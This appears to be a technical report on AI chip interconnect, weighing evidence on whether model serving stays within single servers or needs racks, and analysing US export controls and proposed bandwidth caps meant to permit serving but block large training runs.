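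Other products point towards smaller domains. NVIDIA's HGX Rubin NVL8 is an eight-GPU server with the same NVLink speed per GPU as the rack in the company's June 2026 datasheet. NVIDIA markets it for "high-throughput inter-GPU communication" in agentic AI and projects ten times as many tokens per megawatt as an eight-GPU B200 server on Kimi K2 Thinking. It claims a gain of up to tenfold for the Rubin rack over the GB200 rack. The domain stays at eight GPUs in the first comparison and 72 in the second, so its size can't explain either gain. The server comparison also uses a faster sparse number format for Rubin only, which makes the improvement look larger.

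However, NVIDIA also advertises the eight-GPU server for training MoE models with a quarter as many GPUs as the B200 version. A small scale-up domain therefore doesn't mean a machine is only for serving, because an operator can connect many small domains over the scale-out network.

The evidence for dedicated prefill chips has weakened. NVIDIA had planned one, Rubin CPX, but has effectively abandoned it in favour of Rubin GPUs for prefill and Groq chips for decoding, according to a summary on daily.dev. Amazon's cloud business is similarly pairing its Trainium 3 chips with Cerebras's WSE-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, according to the same summary. The WSE-3's size lets data move within one piece of silicon instead of between chips.

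### Why buyers want one machine for both jobs

A company that both trains and serves models has good reasons to buy one kind of system for both, even if serving doesn't need all of its network. Demand for serving varies, and training runs end. An operator can move general-purpose racks from one job to the other, while specialised machines may sit idle. A cloud provider can also rent general-purpose racks to more customers, and an owner has more potential buyers for them.

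Ibarra and colleagues report that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has committed to more than a million Ironwood TPUs, about 400,000 bought directly and 600,000 rented from Google, mainly for training but also for inference. Microsoft and OpenAI likewise use GB200 racks for both training and inference. These purchases show that the racks and pods serve models well enough to be worth using, but training alone could justify the size of their networks.

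Reinforcement learning makes flexibility more valuable, because the split between generating answers and updating weights changes with the length of the answers. Long design times also make it more valuable. Vahdat says Google has to predict demand several years before a chip reaches the market. A maker that guesses wrong about the balance between training and serving loses less if its chips can do both.

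Google could build two specialised systems because it has enough training and inference work to keep both busy, but their uses overlap. Vahdat writes that both chips can run various workloads, and Google also intends the 8i for post-training, which includes generating answers for reinforcement learning.

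## How much real serving traffic stays in a single server

The case that most serving stays inside one server is stronger than sales of 72-GPU racks suggest. All but the largest open models fit in a server. Companies own millions of older GPUs in eight-GPU machines and will keep running them for years. Small groups of chips are easier to repair and to keep busy, and linking more chips raises throughput mainly at intermediate speeds per user. But nobody seems to have published data on how many linked chips are used to serve requests worldwide, so the available evidence is partial and indirect, such as token counts and chip sales.

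### Requests, tokens, chip time and money

"Most serving" could mean most requests, most tokens, most computing capacity or most spending. Suppose a company receives 900 requests of 1,000 tokens each for a small model and 100 requests of 20,000 tokens each for a large one. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that programming prompts are often longer than 20,000 tokens. Suppose the large model also needs ten times as much chip time per token and costs 7.5 times as much per token. That is the price gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

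| Share of | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 90% | 10% |
| Tokens | 31% | 69% |
| Chip time | 4% | 96% |
| Spending | 6% | 94% |

If only the small model fits in a server, 90% of this company's requests stay inside one server, but those requests use only 4% of its chip time. Counting requests and counting chip time could therefore give very different, but correct, answers for the same company.

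### Token counts from a routing service

OpenRouter is a company that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. According to its usage data, its ten most-used models processed 121 trillion tokens in one week of late October 2026. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accounted for 43% of that. Five of the ten models, which processed 70% of the tokens, have "Flash" in their names, a label that AI companies give to their smaller, cheaper models.

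Each of these models probably fits in one server. The earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs on four GPUs, and a model five times its size would fit on eight B200s at four bits per weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had just appeared, processed 0.8 trillion tokens that week, compared with 35 trillion for the leading version of V4.1-Flash.

Models rank differently by request count than by total tokens. In OpenRouter's 10,000-token length bracket, a model called jev-1.13 received 603 million requests in a week and GLM 5.3 Flash received 406 million. GLM 5.3 Flash was third by total tokens, while jev-1.13 was not in the top ten.

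The distribution of spending also differs from that of tokens. About 15% of the top ten's tokens went through free model versions, which bring in no revenue. Asplund (2026) estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled after March 2026 while its revenue per token fell by about 60%, as Chinese open models grew to more than half of usage.

OpenRouter also carries only a small part of the world's traffic. Its top ten models processed about 440 trillion tokens in thirty days, or 170 million per second. Epoch AI cites estimates from earlier in 2026 of about 5 billion per second for all providers and 1.2 billion for Google alone. The ten models' OpenRouter traffic would be about 3% of that world total, which has been growing roughly tenfold a year.

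The missing traffic could raise or lower the share of serving that stays in a single server. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) excludes requests sent directly to a model's developer, and many companies buy the largest closed models that way. It also misses models that companies run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter, but they caution that people most often host these models themselves. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* questions the apparent decline for a similar reason, since developers design such models to run efficiently on modest hardware.

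Aubakirova and colleagues' size categories are of little use for telling which models fit in one server and which need a rack. Their "large" category covers every model above 70 billion parameters, so it groups a 120-billion-parameter model with one that has trillions. Their largest named example has 235 billion parameters and would fit on eight H100s even at 16 bits per weight.

### Models that fit in a server may not run in one

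DeepSeek's V3 model fits on eight H200s, yet the company decoded it on groups of 144 GPUs. This is some of the best direct evidence about a large provider's serving layout, and it shows that operators do not always use the smallest group that works. DeepSeek is the most popular developer on OpenRouter, with 26.5% of requests in the week beginning 19 October.

Because the weights of DeepSeek's models are public, other companies can host them too, and each can choose its own layout. A ranking by model therefore combines traffic from very different systems, some of which may use four GPUs and others much larger groups.

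Deployment recipes, by contrast, may overstate how much traffic stays in a single server. vLLM's guides give layouts of four or eight GPUs for DeepSeek's V4 models, which shows that one server can run them. But the guides have to suit small operators as well as large ones, and a busy provider may find a larger group of GPUs cheaper. Published advice for Kimi K3 ranges from eight B300s to 64 or more accelerators.

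Production traces rarely show how much traffic stays in a single server. Moonshot AI released an hour of traffic that records the lengths of prompts and answers and how much cached text they share, but not how many chips handled each request. Companies' public statements often leave this unclear too. NVIDIA names Baseten, DeepInfra and Together AI as companies that serve models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Blackwell. But Blackwell comes in both eight-GPU servers and racks, so we can't tell from this how many chips each company uses to handle a request.

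### Where the chips are

Chip sales figures are firmer, but they describe machines, not the replicas that run on them. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had shipped four million Hopper GPUs and three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Most Hopper GPUs are in eight-GPU servers. Epoch AI calls the 72-GPU rack the "overwhelmingly popular" form of Blackwell but gives no exact split.

Part of its evidence is an NVIDIA statement that the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 racks a week by April 2025. At that rate, the racks installed in the 26 weeks to the end of October would hold 1.9 million GPUs, a little over 60% of all the Blackwells shipped by then. The share would be higher if installation sped up, which seems likely.

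Servers therefore held more of NVIDIA's chips than racks did in October 2025, but not necessarily more of its computing power. At the 16-bit speeds that Xu and colleagues list for the H100 and B200, Hopper GPUs had about 37% of the combined capacity of Hopper and Blackwell. Racks had more than half of that capacity if they contained at least 80% of the Blackwell GPUs.

A count of publicly known clusters appears to conflict with this. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found 460,904 Hopper GPUs in operation on 1 July 2026, against 100,128 Blackwells of the kind that NVIDIA sells mainly in racks and 20,024 in other systems. It concludes that "Hopper is the installed base".

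However, the index covers only about 12% of the Hoppers that NVIDIA had shipped nine months earlier and 4% of the Blackwells. Air Street Press acknowledges that private fleets are much larger than national supercomputers and harder to observe. New chips also take time to install, and the index lists another 308,640 rack-type Blackwells as still being installed. The index is too incomplete to show that Hopper still dominates, but 83% of the Blackwells it found in operation were the rack type, which supports Epoch AI's claim that most Blackwells are.

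Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so Hopper servers from late 2025 could run until 2031. Their share of the world's capacity will shrink much sooner. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The older machines' share of capacity falls even faster for serving coding agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li, another Epoch AI researcher, estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the older chips' performance stayed the same, the hardware in place at the start of that year supplied 38% of the computing power at the end of it, but only 22% of the capacity for agents. Those shares include racks that were already running, so the Hopper servers' share is smaller.

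Operators probably have a reason to keep using every working chip, including those in older servers, because Epoch AI thinks demand is growing by about ten times a year and supply by 3.4 times. Epoch AI also calculates that the Blackwell GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could process the whole world's tokens with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium contexts. But that calculation assumes all of them are installed and used only for serving. Companies also need them for training and research, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the three uses separately. Older servers are well suited to small models, so their share of requests may be larger than their share of computing power.

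### Failures

A tightly linked group stops if any of its GPUs fails, so larger groups stop more often. NVIDIA simulated a cluster of 5,000 four-GPU nodes from its racks and assumed that 2.5% of the nodes would be out of service at any time. The table shows how often all the nodes in a fixed group would be working, calculated from that rate on the assumption that failures are independent and the group has no spares.

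| GPUs in the group | Nodes | Time with every node working |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 97.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 95% |
| 32 | 8 | 82% |
| 64 | 16 | 67% |
| 72 | 18 | 63% |

Spare nodes solve most of this problem. A 64-GPU group that can use any 16 of a rack's 18 nodes would have enough nodes 99% of the time. The other eight of the 72 GPUs must be kept in reserve or used for work that the operator can interrupt. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* (2026) also advises using fewer nodes per rack to improve reliability. A rack is therefore more practical for a 32-GPU or 64-GPU group than for one that needs all 72.

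Real failure rates may differ a lot from NVIDIA's assumption, and many failures share a cause, such as a faulty switch or cooling system. The calculation also leaves out the interruption itself, which affects more users in a wide group than in separate replicas.

### Finding room in a rack

A scheduler is the program that decides which machines run each job. On ordinary clusters, it can spread a job over whatever servers are free, with only a small loss of speed. But a job that relies on NVLink between nodes needs all its nodes in the same rack. NVIDIA explains that Slurm, a widely used scheduler, will by default make a 16-node job wait until one rack has 16 idle nodes, which can lengthen the queue.

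Suppose ten racks each have two free four-GPU nodes. That makes 80 idle GPUs, enough for ten eight-GPU replicas. But the operator can't start a 32-GPU group over NVLink, because no rack has eight free nodes.

NVIDIA advises operators to reserve 16-node blocks for large jobs, such as training MoE models on 128 nodes, and to let jobs of fewer than 32 nodes take single nodes wherever they are free. It also suggests limiting jobs that need the big blocks to 90% of the cluster's GPU hours, so smaller jobs can fill the gaps. This advice concerns training, but a scheduler faces the same problem with serving groups. NVIDIA says most of the complexity of operating these racks comes from the mismatch between the hardware and schedulers that treat it as a flat pool of GPUs. It sells software to manage this.

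SkyPilot, which also sells a scheduler, claims that its product makes 27% more GPUs usable in the same racks. The scheduler keeps each job within a rack, moves jobs to group scattered free nodes, and replaces failed nodes without restarting the job. If the claim is right, a conventional scheduler wastes about 21% of the GPUs that SkyPilot's can use.

A loss of that size would cancel the rack's 15 to 20% throughput lead over servers when running DeepSeek R1 at low speeds, but not its more than twofold lead at 100 tokens per second per user. SkyPilot has an interest in making ordinary schedulers look bad. Its product is for clusters where many jobs of different sizes come and go, and a company that gives whole racks to one popular model for months would lose far less to fragmentation. SkyPilot argues that inference needs fast links between nodes, so it doesn't treat the scheduling problem as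 a reason to avoid racks.

### Demand for each model

Wide groups also need many users of the same model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, needs about 9,000 tokens in progress at once to keep the arithmetic units running its experts fully busy. Few models have that much traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues counted more than 300 active models on OpenRouter in 2025, and by the end of the year no open model had more than a quarter of the open models' tokens.

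Most models on such a service get too little traffic to fill a wide group of GPUs, although a few popular ones can fill many groups. In the October 2026 week, the leading version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 58 million tokens per second across all its hosts. That would occupy about 40 GB300 racks at roughly 20,000 tokens per second per GPU, which is close to the higher of the published results for such a rack running the larger V4-Pro on coding agents. The search model bge-m3 averaged 28 tokens per second, which would leave even a single GPU almost idle.

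Splitting demand among regions makes this worse. More than half of OpenRouter's usage in 2025 came from outside the United States. If a model needs 40 GPUs in total and demand is spread equally over five regions, one eight-GPU server in each region is enough, but a 32-GPU group in each would take 160 GPUs. The operator could instead serve everyone from one place. Ten thousand kilometres of fibre adds only 50 milliseconds each way, so distance alone is seldom a good reason to split a service, though laws that require data to stay in a country may be. A very popular model has enough users in each region for the problem to disappear.

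### The closed models

The main objection to this evidence is that it mostly concerns open models. Tunguz, an investor who analyses OpenRouter's data, writes that open models are still only "a fraction of overall inference". Even on OpenRouter, closed models processed about 70% of tokens on average in the year to November 2025. Anthropic's models alone accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period Aubakirova and colleagues studied. If these models need large groups of chips, most of the money in serving could depend on racks and pods even while most requests do not.

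Their developers generally keep the sizes secret. Xu and colleagues cite estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, that range from 0.4 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters. By the memory bound, the model would need two B200s (a quarter of a server) at the low estimate and four bits per weight, or 13 (just over one and a half servers) at the high estimate and eight bits.

Prices are weak evidence of how large newer models are. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI has a 50% gross margin and that Moonshot AI sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then cost nearly four times as much to serve per output token as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI infers that it is significantly larger. If its weights were also nearly four times as large, they would take up about 2.1 terabytes, too much for one server of B200s or B300s. But the cost depends more on how many parameters each token uses than on how many the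 model has, and faster answers also cost more to produce.

Not all traffic to closed models goes to the largest ones. Epoch AI suspects that many of Google's 1.2 billion tokens per second come from short search requests, and it estimates that GPT-5.4 mini is probably smaller than Kimi K2.6. It says it doesn't know the average size of the models behind current demand.

The hardware is clearer evidence that serving uses large domains. OpenAI serves models on GB200 racks, and Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, which come in pods. Programming made up more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and coding agents often run at speeds where racks have far outperformed single servers. The leading developers probably use wide groups for at least some of this work. But a rack can run nine copies of a model on eight GPUs each as easily as two copies on 32 each, and these companies don't appear to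 have published which arrangement they use.

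## Export rules that count interconnect

It is hard for a government to restrict only training or only inference when the same systems suit both. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and its first rule depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the criteria several times since.

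The rules measure computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts.

| Rule | What it decides | TPP | Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Other tests |
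|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Which chips need a licence | 4,800 or more | 600 GB/s or more as well | None |
| October 2023 | Which data-centre chips need a full licence | 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with high density | No test | Performance density of 5.92 or more for the lower TPP limit |
| January 2026 | Which chips for China get case-by-case review | Under 21,000 | Declared and tested, but no limit | Memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s |
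| November 2026 | When chips for a data centre need a licence because of its customers | Over 12,000,000 in total | No test | Customers with headquarters in China or certain other countries |

### The 2022 test and the H800

Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both limits. The bandwidth limit was 600 GB/s for the two directions combined, or 300 GB/s each way. It covered all of a chip's connections except those to its working memory. BIS refused most applications by default.

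Allowing exports of fast chips with slow links makes sense if the uses that worry the government need many chips working closely together. In 2022, training and supercomputing did, but serving seldom needed more than one server.

NVIDIA responded by slowing the links between chips while keeping their computing speed the same. It sold the A800 in place of the A100, its main data-centre chip before Hopper, and the H800 in place of the H100. The table gives NVIDIA's specifications for the H800 and three other Hopper chips that are relevant to the later rules.

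| Chip | TPP | NVLink, one way | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | 450 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 200 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 450 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 450 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The slower links would have lengthened training only modestly for a developer like Meta. In the Llama 3.1 405B run, the tensor-parallel merges would have taken 1.2 seconds of each step instead of 0.5, making the step about 11% longer if none of the extra time overlapped with computation. The gradient exchange would not have slowed, because it used the slower network between servers.

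DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but the slowest links in its cluster were the ones between servers, which the 2022 rule did not affect. These links were as fast as the ones Meta used between its H100 servers.

### From links to density

In October 2023, BIS announced that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips below the old limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. In a reply to a commenter in the same document, BIS says it kept the transfer-rate test, but the new thresholds contain no such test. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, point out that NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around this parameter. The A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their computing power alone.

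BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined a larger number of smaller chips into an equally powerful system. In 2022, BIS had treated slow links as a serious obstacle to combining chips, but a year later it was worried that buyers would combine even weaker chips.

The rules still mainly targeted training. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800, and it asked for advice on excluding other chips that raised no concern about training large AI systems. For data-centre chips somewhat below the full-licence thresholds, exporters to China only had to notify BIS in advance and wait for its response. This tier covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least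 3.2.

### The H20, a chip suited to decoding

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both parts of that tier, with a TPP slightly under 2,400 and a density of about 2.9. It has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power, but the same NVLink bandwidth and about a fifth more memory bandwidth.

This combination suits decoding, where memory speed matters more than arithmetic. With few users, an H20 can generate tokens at least as fast as an H100, but it is much slower at prefill. Moonshot AI's two-site design accordingly processes long prompts on H200s and decodes on H20s.

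An H20 also gains less than a Blackwell GPU from a wide expert group. It needs about 37 tokens per expert to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 281 for a B200, and eight GPUs already supplied 32 in the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example. A larger group would still save memory on H20s but add little speed.

Training on H20s is possible but expensive, because a developer needs nearly seven of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, plus the extra servers, electricity and network equipment.

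The government later restricted the H20 anyway. In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that it would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The rules therefore counted interconnect again, this time for a chip whose main strength was inference. A few months later, the government agreed to grant licences for the H20.

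### Whether to restrict chips for serving

The main argument for restricting such chips is that inference has become part of training. *The H20 Problem*, from the US think tank IFP, describes inference as central to training and fine-tuning, although people once saw it as secondary. Reinforcement learning supports this view, since generating answers can take about half of each training step and doesn't need a training network. A developer could use H20s to generate answers and save its better chips for updating the weights.

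Restricting serving also fits the government's stated aims. In 2022, BIS said it was concerned about military planning, autonomous weapons and surveillance, all of which depend on running models as well as training them. In 2023, it referred to both the development and deployment of AI models. A rule that covered only training would leave China free to use any capable model it already had, including the open models its companies publish.

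More chips would also let Chinese companies serve many more people. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that with 100,000 H200s, DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reports.

The case for selling the chips is largely commercial. Companies told BIS that its 2022 rule was helping Chinese suppliers and would lead foreign manufacturers to avoid American components. BIS accepted that its restrictions might give Chinese companies an opening. These comments were about the whole rule, but they apply especially to serving chips, because serving is the larger and more ordinary market. When announcing its latest rule, BIS (2026) said the United States wanted other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

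The effect of export limits depends partly on how quickly Chinese chips could replace American ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that current policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Refusing the sales would therefore leave a shortage for now, but over several years it could also give Chinese developers a stronger reason to write their software for domestic chips.

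The commercial argument doesn't depend on serving chips being harmless. The claim that these chips contribute little to frontier development was reasonable in 2022, but it is hard to defend now that developers use so much of their computing power to generate answers for reinforcement learning.

### The January 2026 limits

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200's computing power is more than three times the 2022 limit, and its interconnect bandwidth is 1.5 times the limit. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the H200 is well suited to both large-scale training and inference, so BIS can't be relying on a difference between the two.

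Even so, the memory bandwidth limit differs from the earlier thresholds because it restricts what decoding needs most. A B200, which reads memory at 8 TB/s, exceeds both that limit and the TPP limit.

Interconnect has a smaller role. The exporter must declare each chip's interconnect bandwidth, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips don't exceed the declared figure. The laboratory also checks TPP, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. BIS defines interconnect bandwidth much as it did in 2022, as the total across all of a chip's inputs and outputs in both directions. Links to other chips in the same package don't count.

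This gives BIS reliable figures but does not limit the bandwidth. An exporter could declare any value and still qualify. BIS could add a limit later without creating a new definition or test.

Other conditions limit how many chips can be sold to China and what buyers can do with them. For each product, the total computing power sold to China may not exceed half of the total sold for use in the United States. CNAS (2026) assumes that NVIDIA sold two million H200s, 85% of them to US customers, which would allow China up to 850,000. A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to transfer models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission. BIS is thus trying to control some of the results of training through licence terms rather than through the hardware.

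### Counting computing power across sites

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent chips abroad. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips.

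The rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

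The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, also limited total TPP. It would have given most countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. It also treated sales of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to one recipient as low risk, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and has since withdrawn most of it.

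If each GPU in a GB200 rack counts as 40,000, the new limit is 300 GPUs, or just over four racks. A GB300 rack has identical links but 1.5 times the 4-bit speed, so each of its GPUs would probably count as 60,000, and the limit would be 200 GPUs, or fewer than three racks. For Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, the limit is about 760 GPUs, or 95 servers.

Four GB200 racks could hold 18 replicas of Kimi K3 on 16 GPUs each, or eight expert groups of 32 GPUs with some chips left over. By IAPS's estimate of users per chip, 760 H200s could serve about six million people a month. But at the rate used earlier, serving the most popular version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter would take about 40 GB300 racks, more than ten times the limit.

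The same four racks would be slow for training a large model:

- Llama 3.1 405B would take just over four years at 40% of the chips' peak speed.
- DeepSeek-V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s had a TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. Its initial training took just under two months, so four GB200 racks would need about five months at the same fraction of peak speed.
- Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on smaller models would often fit, because they require far less computing.

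So the limit rules out the largest training runs and the largest inference services, but allows modest amounts of training or inference. An operator can't avoid the limit by showing that its customers only run inference.

Under this rule, BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, regardless of how fast the links are. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. In 2023, by contrast, BIS said that computers connected over long distances through the internet did not count as a supercomputer.

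The newer approach covers low-communication training better than a test based on high bandwidth, which might have missed Google DeepMind's training run across four regions. But its definition also seems to cover ordinary serving replicas that share only a router, since the router balances work among them.

Unrelated data centres are a harder case because a company could rent three racks from each of several operators and train across them with DiLoCo. Each operator would be below the limit, and whether the sites count as linked might depend on who set up the connection. Eight such sites would together have roughly 1,700 GPUs, enough to train DeepSeek-V3 in less than a month if the chips ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's did. Nobody has shown that DiLoCo works well at that scale, though the good results so far used eight learners.

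### What a limit on each chip's links would do now

BIS could bring back a limit on interconnect bandwidth, since laboratories already measure it. In 2022, such a limit would have mainly slowed training. It would now slow both training and inference, and by some measures it would slow inference more.

Training does three times as much arithmetic per token as prefill but only twice as many tensor-parallel merges. It therefore does more arithmetic per byte sent, so slow links affect it less.

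Cutting the links between eight B200s from 900 GB/s to 300 GB/s, the old limit, would lengthen Llama 3.1 405B's prefill of 8,192 tokens by about 30% and training on the same number of tokens by about 21%. These estimates assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and don't overlap communication with arithmetic. MoE models should follow a similar pattern, because training also doubles the number of expert exchanges. Overlap is easier in training, so the real difference between the two slowdowns could be larger.

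The limit would barely slow decoding for one user, because the messages are so small, but with 256 users it would add about 8 milliseconds to each token. That is a serious delay for a service that aims to produce a token every 20 milliseconds. Wide expert groups would still work, but with little bandwidth to spare, since the earlier estimate was that decoding needs about 220 GB/s per chip.

A lower limit would not separate training from serving either. Gradients are the only traffic unique to training, and they averaged 1 to 3 GB/s per GPU in Llama's run, so a limit would have to be below that to restrict them. Even at 3 GB/s, the merges for a single 8,192-token prompt would take about 39 seconds. Serving would be unaffected only for models small enough to fit on one chip, so the limit would separate large models from small ones.

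A limit on each chip also can't distinguish a server from a rack, because Blackwell GPUs have the same NVLink bandwidth in both.

A government that wants to slow both training and serving can do so more directly by limiting computing power, memory bandwidth or the number of chips, as BIS now does, than by limiting interconnect. To slow only training, it would have to restrict the traffic that leaves a whole group of chips without restricting the links inside a replica.

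## Capping bandwidth to permit serving but not training

Several researchers have proposed letting chips keep their fast links inside a group while making the group's connection to everything outside very slow. Prompts and answers are small enough to get through, so the group could still serve a model. Gradients are far larger, so a large training run spread over many such groups would take many times longer than usual. Most of the proposals call the group a "pod", but "capped group" is a clearer name because it is unrelated to Google's TPU pods.

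A bandwidth cap would mainly be useful in agreements where one side has to show the other that its data centres aren't training large new models. An inspector would need to know which chips connect to which and how much data leaves each group. The operator could keep its weights, code and users' conversations private.

### From fixed sets to slow network links

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, introduced the idea in 2024 and called it a "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed set as a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another. The chips would test for tampering and stop working if someone changed their firmware or connected an extra chip.

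The same paper describes an alternative, the adjustable cap. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity, check the identity of every chip it connected to, and refuse to communicate with more than a set number of others. A regulator could raise or lower that number for each owner.

Both methods depend on security features in the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, November 2024) instead proposes putting the limit in the network equipment, with the aim of also covering chips already in use. A physical switch would set each group's outside connection to either about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) or the usual 400 gigabits per second, and inspectors and cameras would check its position. The limit is easy to reverse, which helps if the rules change but would also let a government that left the agreement restore full speed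 quickly.

In 2026, researchers turned to prototypes and detailed designs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whom Scher supervised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tested a traffic monitor on real GPUs. They cite a separate prototype by Amodo that limits bandwidth for individual server trays.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a looser limit. Each group would be a whole GB200 rack, and its outside connection could carry up to 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) in each direction, a thousand times the 2024 figure. A router would send each request to a random group so that groups could not easily pass data to one another.

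Capped groups could also become a condition for exporting chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes tightening export controls only for less secure chips and lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the features that could make a chip more secure.

### The 2024 calculation

Scher and Thiergart based their limit on Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B. They chose groups of 128 H100s, enough for one copy of the model in that run, so each group's gradient traffic is the 131 GB/s calculated earlier.

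For serving, they started from Meta's measurement of 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them. A group of 128 GPUs then takes in

$$\frac{5{,}000}{16} \times 128 \times \frac{17}{8} \text{ bytes} = 85{,}000 \text{ bytes per second},$$

or 85 KB/s. Sending answers takes less, about 17 KB/s, because decoding is slower than prefill. Gradient exchange therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving.

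Low-communication training narrows this gap. Scher and Thiergart assumed that groups could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which reduces the bandwidth training needs from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s, still 154 times what serving needs. They proposed a cap of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. This would give serving about 50% more bandwidth than it needs, but low-communication training would take about 100 times as long. By their estimate, other ways of splitting a large training run among capped groups would also be far too slow.

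At 125 KB/s, sending one full set of Llama's gradients would take 75 days, but so would loading the model into a group's memory. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, to load models and other large files. They say all these numbers are illustrative and that the lack of public data on large serving systems is a major source of error.

### What a busy rack sends now

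Serving systems have become much faster since then. The calculations in the next two tables are new to this report. They apply the 2024 method, with 17 bits per token, to 2026 benchmark results and assume that all 72 GPUs in a rack work at the reported rate.

| Test | Tokens per second per GPU | Text in and out of a rack | Multiple of 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 on GB200 | 12,587 | 1.9 MB/s | 15 |
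| DeepSeek R1 on GB200 | 14,659 | 2.2 MB/s | 18 |
| DeepSeek R1 on Rubin | 16,435 | 2.5 MB/s | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with coding agents on GB200 | 65,387 | 10 MB/s | 80 |

The first two results are the highest in SemiAnalysis's comparisons of racks with servers. The Rubin result is from the MLPerf benchmark, as listed in NVIDIA's *AI Inference*, and the agent result is from SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72*.

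All four far exceed the 2024 cap. Llama's rate in the original calculation was 313 tokens per second per GPU, a fortieth of the Kimi K2.5 rate. Newer chips and the change from dense to MoE models each explain part of the increase.

The cap applies separately to each direction, and serving often moves more data in one direction than the other. In the Kimi K2.5 test, prompts were eight times as long as answers, so about 1.7 MB/s would enter the rack and 0.2 MB/s would leave it.

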